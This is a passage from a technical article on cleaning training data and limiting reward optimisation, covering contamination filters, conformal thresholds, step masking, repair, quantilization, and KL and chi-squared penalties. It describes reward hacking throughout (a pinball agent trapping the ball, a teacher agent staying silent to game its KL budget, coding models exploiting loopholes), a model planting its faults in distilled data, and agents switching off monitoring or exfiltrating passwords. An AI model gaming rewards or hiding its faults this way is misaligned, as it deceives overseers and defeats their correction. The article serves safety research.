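| 0.5% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 1.16% | 0.44% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 7.7% |

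If half the episodes in a pool are bad, strict filtering still leaves a larger bad share than the example pool had before any filtering, so it is useful to check where data come from. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a small sample from each supplier to check whether the supplier's bad share exceeds a chosen limit. The test's guarantee covers only how often it wrongly excludes a supplier, so some contaminated suppliers may still pass.

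A text filter could realistically miss 20% of the bad episodes. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), the best moderation method tested, GPT-4o, removed 1,108 of 1,500 harmful questions and missed the other 26%.

Even a small share of harmful examples can make a model much less safe. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples without a filter. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of test prompts when none of the examples were harmful, 21.9% when 5% were, and 33.7% when 10% were, so the first 50 harmful examples raised the rate more than the next 50 did.

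The number of bad episodes may matter as well as their share. With the harmful share fixed at 10%, models protected by Booster, an earlier defence, gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time after training on 500 examples and 33.6% of the time after training on 2,000.

### Where to cut

The easiest rule is to remove a fixed share, such as the 20% removed to make SafeTulu. This makes filters easy to compare, but the right share depends on b, which the engineer usually doesn't know. Removing 20% of the example pool discards 1,500 good episodes even if the ranking is perfect. If 3,000 of the 10,000 episodes were bad, a perfect ranking would still leave 1,000 bad episodes in the remaining 8,000.

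An engineer who has some known bad examples can move the threshold until it catches nearly all of them, which gives a direct estimate of m. The estimate is rough when there are few examples. If a threshold catches all 20 episodes in a random sample of bad ones, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Known bad examples are also rarely a random sample, because people tend to find the obvious ones first.

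*GradShield* sets its threshold without labelled examples. It fits one bell curve to the pool's scores, then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, the harmful episodes probably form a group of their own, and the threshold separates the two groups. The provider then fine-tunes a model on the remaining data and tests it. The threshold becomes stricter if the model is unsafe and looser if it does its task too poorly.

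With 1,000 episodes and one search for a threshold, the attack success rate was 1% when 10% of the data were harmful, 26% when half were, and 95% when 90% were. A second search lowered the rate to 1% for the half-harmful data and 25% for the 90% harmful data. Each new search requires another training run. The method also assumes that the safety test is accurate, and it can't correct for a fault that the test doesn't measure.

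A threshold can also move during training. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Before each pass through the data, the model writes its own answer to every prompt. If a reward model scores that answer above the preferred response, the program drops the pair. The threshold rises as the model improves, but errors in the reward model can remove good pairs.

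### Calibrating on held-out trusted episodes

An engineer without any bad examples can instead choose g, the share of good episodes to keep. This method is called conformal calibration, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to use it to detect outliers. It needs n trusted episodes that were not used to build the score. Let s be an episode's distance from trusted behaviour, so that a high s is suspicious, and let α = 1 − g be the share of good episodes the engineer is willing to lose.

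1. Sort the n held-out episodes from lowest s to highest.
2. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. Keep every pool episode that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 held-out episodes and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new good episode from the same source as the 99 will fail with a probability of at most α. When all 100 episodes are ranked by score, the new one is equally likely to take any place, and it fails only if it has one of the ten highest scores.

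This holds for any score, even a useless one, because the guarantee covers g but not m. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a threshold that limited false alarms to 10% of harmless online comments caught 70% of the toxic ones. At the same rates, a filter on the example pool would miss 150 bad episodes, or 1.7% of what remains. A random score calibrated the same way would keep about 90% of both the good and the bad episodes, so the bad share would stay at 5%.

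The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates a monitor for robots in operation on 19 successful runs with α = 0.05, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold could give this guarantee. The theory implies that such a threshold has about a one-in-seven chance of rejecting more than 10% of good runs, twice the intended limit. With 1,000 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, the threshold usually passes between 88% and 92% of good episodes.

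Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, offer a stronger guarantee, which holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but the filter may catch fewer bad episodes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), another robot monitor, has a weaker guarantee. It leaves out the small correction for the size of the calibration set and treats its error level as approximate.

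All of this assumes that the held-out episodes and the good episodes in the pool are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the combined set is equally likely. Pools often violate this assumption. If one operator recorded the trusted set and six recorded the pool, good episodes from the other five may fail at a rate far above α. Undetected bad episodes among the held-out ones can raise the threshold and let bad episodes in the pool pass. With 99 held-out episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If five of the 99 are bad and have the five highest scores, the threshold is the score of a bad episode.

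Even when the assumption holds, a threshold that passes 90% of episodes overall can reject every episode from rare situations. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating the threshold separately for each group, which requires held-out episodes from each.

Many rejected episodes will be unusual but harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a second model that clears the benign anomalies. A similar check could be worthwhile for the example pool, since 950 of the 1,350 episodes the lenient filter rejects are good.

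### Discarding or down-weighting

A discard threshold gives each episode a weight of 0 or 1, while soft filtering allows any weight in between. Soft filtering suits uncertain scores because an episode just below the threshold still contributes to training. Density-ratio weights can exceed 1, so researchers usually cap them.

Suppose a classifier gives 50 of the 10,000 episodes a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1. A common measure of how much data the weighted pool is worth is

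effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective number of episodes here is 14,950² / 509,950, or about 438. Results would vary between samples almost as much as if the engineer had only 438 equally weighted episodes. A cap of 2 raises the effective number to about 9,951. But if the large weights were correct, the cap introduces bias, because it leaves the 50 episodes with 1% of the total weight when they should have a third.

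Pandian and Baheri's error bound shows the same trade-off. The sampling error is proportional to the cap C, and the error from an inaccurate classifier is proportional to (1 + C)². Raising the cap from 2 to 5 multiplies the first by 2.5 and the second by 4. When only 5% of the pool is bad, a cap of 2 easily meets their condition for adding no bias.

Small weights can add up. If each of the 500 bad episodes has a weight of 0.1 and each good one has a weight of 1, the bad ones make up 0.5% of the total weight. If the engineer then adds 90,000 bad episodes from the web, also weighted 0.1, the bad episodes' share of the total weight rises to nearly half.

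A small weight also gives little protection in situations that only bad episodes cover. Because there is no other action to copy there, a policy that minimises the cloning loss will copy the bad action at any weight above zero, even 0.001.

Hu and colleagues learn the weights during fine-tuning. The model trains on the pool together with 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. An example's weight rises if the model predicts it better than the weighted average and falls if worse. This comparison matters because good and harmful examples both lost weight when the researchers let each weight change independently.

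With 10% harmful data, the share of unsafe answers fell from 33.7% to 1.2%, and it was only 1.5% even with 90% harmful data. The safe answers also train the model directly, so the weights don't account for all of the drop. However, Lisa, an older method that mixes in safe data without down-weighting harmful data, left 23.7% unsafe answers in the 10% test. The main task was classifying the sentiment of short texts, which look nothing like harmful conversations, so the two may have been unusually easy to separate. The method also kept unsafe answers low on maths problems (2.0%) and general instructions (2.3%).

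### Episodes, steps and tokens

Discarding a whole episode can waste a lot of good behaviour. If each of the 500 bad episodes has 50 steps and only 10 of those are bad, discarding all 500 episodes loses 20,000 good steps.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried to save such steps when training a coding agent on runs by a stronger model. They took 5,000 runs that fixed a software bug and 5,000 that failed. In a sample of 20 failed runs, they had found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. Another language model, the critic, labelled each step of the failed runs. The training loss for a run is then

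−Σ w_t log π(a_t | h_t),

where a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything that happened before it. The weight w_t is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. A harmful step stays in the history, so the agent can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs:

| Training data | Problems solved |
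| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| All runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs without their harmful steps | 32.2% |
| All runs without their harmful steps | 29.4% |

Masking harmful steps beat discarding failed runs by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). That gain is only slightly larger than the average change of about 1.1 points from retraining the same model with a different random seed. Training on failed runs alone gives better evidence, as masking raised the score from 28.5% (average of three training runs) to 29.7% (average of two).

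On 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors could explain why masking steps in successful runs hurt results. The critic compared every step with the shortest correct path, so it may have penalised useful exploration. An article on the same work, JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, advises tuning the critic's strictness for each dataset. Labelling the 5,000 failed runs cost $660.

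*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It finds mistakes by searching the terminal's output for error messages, and masks the action that caused each one. It exempts errors that come from reproducing a bug or running tests, since these are a normal part of the work. Masking improved performance by over 2 points.

Step filters need their own calibration. If a threshold wrongly flags 10% of good steps, independently of one another, and the engineer discards every episode with a flagged step, only 0.5% of good 50-step episodes remain. The surgical-robot monitor avoids this by calibrating its threshold on the highest score in each run.

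Masking individual steps is risky when the harm comes from a sequence of steps. Suppose an agent collects passwords in ten ordinary-looking steps and sends them to a stranger in the eleventh. Masking only the eleventh step still trains the agent on collecting the passwords, so the engineer should discard the whole run.

Similarly, masking a dangerous sentence in a chatbot's answer still trains the model to start answering that kind of request. Longer episodes also have more influence, because language-model training usually adds up the loss over tokens. If bad episodes make up 1.16% of what the lenient filter keeps and are three times as long as good ones, they supply 3.4% of the tokens.

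### Repairing episodes

Repair keeps the situation and replaces the bad behaviour. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) compared repair with exclusion. Because the original safety data are usually private, the researchers had each model write its own safety-related prompts and answer them. They removed trivial, garbled, repetitive or off-topic prompts and used a second model to flag unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total. They then either excluded the flagged episodes or rewrote the answers to be safe. These safety episodes made up 10% of the data for later fine-tuning on tasks such as maths and medical questions.

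The table gives the average share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on each of five tasks:

| Safety episodes in the fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Unsafe answers excluded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Repair was far better than exclusion for Llama 3 but made almost no difference for OLMo 2, which was already safer. Fang and colleagues think repair helped because the prompts with unsafe answers were the hardest ones, which exclusion removes. They also drew half the safety episodes from these hard prompts when there were enough of them, so the gain may come from that emphasis as well as from the rewriting.

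Adding more safety data could make a model less safe. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on school maths, its unsafe answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share of safety data grew from 10% towards 30%. With 10% safety data, most task scores hardly changed, but Mistral lost nine points on a test of working out what pronouns refer to and four on medical questions.

In the example pool, a reviewer could go through the lenient filter's 1,350 rejects, restore the 950 good ones and repair the 400 bad ones. If every repair succeeded, the pool would still hold 10,000 episodes, and 1% of them would be bad. Doing the same after the strict filter would leave only 0.25% bad, but the reviewer would have to check 4,275 episodes.

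Repair works best when nothing follows the bad behaviour, as with a single answer to a prompt. If someone rewrites the third command in an agent's run, the recorded output of that command and everything after it may no longer match the new command, unless the run can be restarted from that point.

Physical robot recordings are harder still to repair. If a gripper crushed a cup, nobody can edit the recording to show what a gentler grip would have done. An expert can label the moment before the crush with a better action, which is enough for behaviour cloning. But checking that the new action works requires a robot or an accurate simulator, and at that point it may be easier to record a new demonstration.

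### Choosing among the options

The engineer can start by estimating how many good episodes they would give up to remove one more bad one. In the example pool, the strict filter is worth using only if that number is more than 38. For a clumsy grasp, the number might be one or two, and even the lenient filter would discard too many good episodes. For an episode that teaches an agent to switch off its monitoring, it might be in the hundreds.

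| | Good episodes are plentiful | Good episodes are scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing a bad episode is costly | Use a strict threshold and discard whole episodes | Use a strict threshold, then review the rejects, restoring good ones and repairing bad ones where possible |
| Missing a bad episode is cheap | Use a lenient threshold and discard whole episodes | Down-weight doubtful episodes or mask their bad steps |

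Episodes in the same pool can need different treatment. For example, an engineer with thousands of ordinary grasps but only a dozen recoveries from a dropped object can apply a strict threshold to the grasps and check the recoveries by hand.

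## Combining the filter with a reward

Even a perfectly filtered pool contains only recorded behaviour, so a policy usually needs a reward to do much better than its demonstrators. But optimising the policy for that reward moves it away from the episodes that people vetted.

An engineer can still use a reward by limiting how far the policy may go to earn it.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better actions in trusted behaviour instead of looking for the single best action.

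1. Start from D, the distribution of trusted behaviour. D(a) is the probability that a trusted person takes action a.
2. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a share q of D.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to how common each is under D.

With q = 1, this is plain imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to choosing the highest-scoring action that a trusted person would ever take.

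The kept actions have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. It gives discarded actions a probability of 0, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets only the remainder. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Suppose trusted people cause a disaster in one of every 10,000 choices. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer causes it in at most one of every 1,000, even if the proxy reward ranks the disaster above everything else. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are disastrous. The same reasoning limits expected cost. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, it is at most 10 times that of trusted behaviour at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01.

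The same arithmetic applies if an engineer filters the pool first, then ranks the surviving episodes by proxy reward and clones the top tenth. In the example pool of 10,000 episodes, the strict filter left 25 bad episodes among 5,725. If all 25 hack the reward, they make up 4.4% of the top tenth. The share of bad episodes could be 11.6% after the lenient filter and 50% without a filter. Selecting by reward therefore makes a stricter similarity filter more worthwhile.

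The bound applies only to a single choice. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one step at a time, a particular sequence of three steps can become 1,000 times as frequent, and after ten steps the bound is useless. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ranking whole episodes avoids this compounding, but good whole episodes are harder to find than good single steps.

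### How much hidden harm the bound allows

Carey divides true performance into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. Demonstrations are k-adequate if their average implicit reward is no worse than −k:

average of I(a) under D ≥ −k.

Suppose the omitted effects can only do harm, so I is never positive. Since a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as frequent, it multiplies the average hidden harm by at most 1/q:

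average of (U + I) under Q ≥ average of U under Q − k/q.

If the demonstrations have an average proxy reward of 10 and k is 0.5, imitation guarantees a true performance of 9.5. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer could lose up to 5 to hidden harm, so it needs an average proxy reward of 14.5 to match that guarantee. At q = 0.01, it needs 59.5. A small q is worth using only if the proxy reward rises steeply among the best demonstrations.

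Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can cancel hidden harms in the demonstrations, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. If the hidden benefit of an action can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, or 9c at q = 0.1.

Which strategy has the best worst case depends on what the hidden effects could be:

| Hidden effects of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
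| --- | --- |
| Benefits are limited, harms are not | Quantilization |
| Harms are limited to c, benefits are unlimited | Imitation or pure optimisation, whichever guarantees more |
| Neither is limited | Imitation |

In the second case, pure optimisation guarantees the highest available proxy reward minus c. If the highest proxy reward is 30 and no action can do more than 5 units of hidden harm, optimisation guarantees 25, compared with 9.5 for imitation. If the hidden harm could reach 25, optimisation guarantees only 5.

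Carey also proves that when harms are unlimited, any strategy that sometimes takes an action outside the demonstrations has no guarantee, because the demonstrations contain no evidence about how bad such an action could be.

### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that invited hacking:

| Task | Proxy reward | True aim | Demonstrations | How reinforcement learning hacked the proxy |
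| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were networks that cloned only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. They achieved a higher true reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q did not. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but this held on all three tasks only for the reinforcement learning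 baseline.

Video Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, because the hidden effect there could only be harmful. A shortage of data may partly explain the disappointing result. The top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 episodes for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. The theory assumes that the quantilizer can sample from the trusted distribution itself, but a network trained on four episodes can only roughly approximate that distribution.

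### Tasks beyond the demonstrators

The most serious objection to quantilization is that some tasks require behaviour that people very rarely produce. Suppose one in a million plans written by competent biologists would cure a certain disease. A quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million to find such a plan reliably, and the bound would then allow any disaster to become a million times as frequent.

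The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this argument about language models that imitate human writing. The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to generate many answers and return the best. With N answers, no answer becomes more than N times as frequent as it was in the original model, but the cost grows with N. A thousand samples provide about ten bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The essay suggests that a developer would get more ability by spending the money on a larger model. It also warns that the rarest samples may not resemble any human's work and could include imitations of a deceptive AI.

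A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant for easier cases, where the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. On this view, they should be compared with a system that optimises the proxy without imitating anyone. A developer could reduce the compute needed by training a student model on the selected answers instead of sampling a thousand answers for every question.

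That is a reasonable defence of quantilization for tasks like customer service, where matching the best tenth of human answers would be valuable, but it doesn't help with the disease. Another commenter proposes adding the model's own outputs to its training data, so that the standard of work it learns from gradually improves. But each round at q = 0.1 would allow a disaster to become up to 10 times as frequent, so three rounds would allow it to become up to 1,000 times as frequent.

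### Penalties for leaving the trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the learned reward for response y to prompt x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

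The sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero if the new policy π matches the reference policy π_ref, and infinite if π ever gives a response that π_ref never would. The reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, so filtering the fine-tuning data also changes the reference.

This penalty has no fixed cap like the quantilizer's 1/q. As *GARDO* (2025) explains, the policy that maximises the objective is

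π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference produces a certain bad response once in 10,000 times, the reward model overrates that response by 10 points compared with everything else, and β is 1. The response's weight rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the policy produces it 69% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would produce it at most 0.1% of the time. A larger β would help, but to choose it the engineer would have to know how large the reward model's errors can be.

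Laidlaw and colleagues prefer their chi-squared penalty to KL divergence because KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows much more slowly as behaviour becomes rarer under the reference. In the example, the KL divergence is about 5.7, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which they penalise, is about 69.

They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it is at least

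(1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where r is now the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. If the proxy improves by 2 standard deviations, χ² is 4 and r is 0.8, the true reward improves by at least (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If the policy strays further for the same proxy improvement, so that χ² is 16, the bound becomes −0.5 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

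Their experiments compared the two penalties. These are the median true rewards (higher is better) when the penalty covered both situations and actions, or whole responses in the case of the chatbot:

| Environment | Base policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control | −72.6 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
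| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chi-squared penalty did better than the KL penalty each time, but the difference was large only in the tomato task. In that small grid world, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the chatbot, the gap of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Either penalty was far better than no penalty, which left the chatbot at 9.16.

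The table reports the best penalty strength for each method, judged by true reward, which an engineer couldn't measure. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, and this may matter more in practice than its small lead at the best setting.

For a chatbot that answers once, penalising unusual responses is equivalent to penalising unusual situations. The two penalties differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because many small changes can add up to an unfamiliar situation, as they did for the insulin controller.

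### Limiting the region or the reward

A distance penalty treats every departure from the reference alike, even where the reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead penalise only actions outside the reward model's training data. Their method estimates ρ(a|s), the probability that token a follows text s in those data. It then assigns each token a value, meaning the total reward to expect after choosing it:

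value(s, a) = the usual estimate if ρ(a|s) > 0

value(s, a) = the lowest possible value otherwise.

A neural network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a working version needs a small cutoff instead of exactly zero.

To test the idea, Dai and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to copy its preferences. The small models agreed with the large one on 75.91% of comparisons when responses contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.10% when responses contained unsupported tokens, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

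During reinforcement learning, their method kept raising the large model's score at distances from the starting policy where the KL penalty had already failed. They caution that real human preferences vary more than a model's. The method also assumes that the reward model is accurate. Preference data include answers that people rejected, so a bad answer can be fully supported, and then only the reward counts against it.

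Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the goal of training. The policy tries to match the reward of a human demonstration for the same prompt:

new reward = −(reward of the response − reward of the demonstration)².

If the demonstration scores 7, a response that scores 7 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 9 gets −4, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the score above the demonstration's.

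In one experiment, the reward was the probability that a fixed language model gave to the text. Maximising it produced repetitive, unnatural writing that scored better than real Wikipedia passages. Matching came within 1% of the demonstrations' average reward and raised a judge's naturalness rating from 0.20 for the original model to 0.32.

On a task of writing positive film reviews, a carefully tuned KL penalty could match the demonstrations' reward, but small changes in its strength changed the behaviour drastically. The matching method needs no such tuning. However, it rules out exceeding the demonstrations, which was the main reason for using a reward. It also can't distinguish a good response from a hack with the same score.

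### When the reference is a learned copy

The exact probability that a trusted person would take an action is unknown, so the reference is usually a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit relative to such a model is unreliable for controlling a capable agent.

Part of the trouble is the direction in which KL divergence is measured. Training makes the predictor give reasonable probabilities to things that people do, but doesn't force it to give zero probability to things they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the predictor exactly will take that action 1% of the time, and its KL divergence will be zero from the predictor but infinite from the people.

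New situations make this worse. The argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible explanation of the demonstrations and favours simple ones:

1. Take any explanation that fits the data, such as "this is an honest clerk".
2. Construct a twin: "this is an honest clerk until event E, and then does whatever earns the most reward". E is something simple that has never happened.
3. If describing the twin takes Δ extra bits, the predictor initially gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
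4. Both make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's.
5. After E, the predictor must therefore give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. An agent can switch to it at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ is 20, the predictor gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, but switching adds only 20 bits, or about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the agent's divergence from the predictor. Over 10,000 tokens, this averages 0.0014 nats per token, so a penalty could easily fail to prevent the switch. More training data help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

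Researchers tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that is weak by current standards. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference. The agent had a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable way to earn reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the budget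 per token was smaller.

GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if the predictor gives it a probability of one in 22,026. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have raised that probability only to about one in 2,200. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,026 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence.

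The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictor into simple, inhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which is another premise of the full argument. There were also few runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

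A learned reference can also be too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied policies that predict an action and a spread around it. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the penalty for a small deviation grows without limit and training becomes unstable, even if the predicted action is good.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models give an action 30%, 25% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, a policy is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator as it is to this reference.

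Nobody knows how to compute the proposal for a realistic model. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe could happen, because all the networks could fail to account for the same possibility.

### Filtering during training or afterwards

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new episodes, so engineers can filter each batch before the policy learns from it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this by comparing the quality of the reasoning steps with the correctness of the final answer. The danger is that the policy adapts to the filter.

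Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 episodes are hacks, and a filter catches 95% of them without discarding any honest episodes. Of the 9,050 episodes that remain, 50 (0.55%) are hacks. Cloning these episodes once does little to teach the policy to hack. But continued reinforcement learning can select for the hacks that the filter misses. If each round doubles their odds relative to honest answers, they will make up 85% of the surviving episodes after ten rounds.

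Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* therefore suggests filtering after reinforcement learning. Developers would train a strong model by reinforcement learning without filtering out hacks. They would then generate episodes with it, remove the bad ones, and train a fresh or earlier model to imitate the rest. Imitation takes much less compute than the original reinforcement learning, so they could repeat this step with better filters. They could also choose tasks on which the strong model rarely hacks, and they would lose little by discarding an episode because the model could produce another.

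The filter then doesn't need to be as reliable, because nothing is optimising against it. It can still miss subtle sabotage, and Redwood Research warns that the new model may inherit the old one's faults even from episodes that contain no bad actions. A strong model could also plant its faults in the data to preserve them.

Filtering episodes after training can recover much of the ability lost to reward hacking. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) trained a small model on maths problems that contained a loophole. The model's true accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on clean problems. Identifying hacked episodes by their gradients and fine-tuning on the rest recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. Filtering by the proxy reward is less effective. *Countdown-Code* (2026) kept only episodes with a full proxy reward, but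 about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining episodes (roughly 190) were hacks.

Even a perfect filter doesn't remove a habit the model already has. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding episodes, half of which were hacks. After perfect filtering, the model still hacked about 30% of the time when a prompt encouraged it to, the same as before fine-tuning.

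The researchers' own method reduced this to zero, although only a fifth of the hacked episodes had labels. It trains a removable add-on to the model on the labelled hacks, then freezes it while a second add-on learns from the unlabelled episodes. The aim is to collect the hacking behaviour in the first add-on. Training on the labelled hacks was therefore more useful than discarding them would have been.

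### Staying near a clean reference

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief training on clean examples can guide later reinforcement learning. They recorded the main directions in which the model's parameters changed during the clean training, then kept only the part of each reinforcement learning update that lay along those directions.

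They used maths problems with a loophole in the prompt and measured true reward without it. All the methods in the table also had a weak KL penalty:

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
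| One clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole. The rival methods also had no clean examples to use. Still, the first three methods collapsed to zero, which shows that a weak KL penalty was not enough here. Allowing more directions left the policy freer both to learn and to hack. With one direction, the proxy reward did not reach the level typical of hacking within 400 steps, but with five or ten, the model began hacking at about step 200.

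Gradient regularisation, the second method in the table, comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It steers training towards solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward, on the theory that the proxy is more accurate there. The method is meant to avoid the KL penalty's limit on how much a policy can learn. In this test it delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

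A stronger KL penalty helps only if the reference is good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. With a limit of 0.1 nats, a policy can hack up to about 8% of the time if its reference hacks 1% of the time, and up to about 51% if its reference hacks 30% of the time.

Staying close to a flawed reference can also block improvement. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong KL penalty made hacks less common among accepted answers than among the original model's. Strengthening the penalty removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another setting, hacks grew from 5.1% to 100% of accepted answers, so the original model would have been a much better reference.

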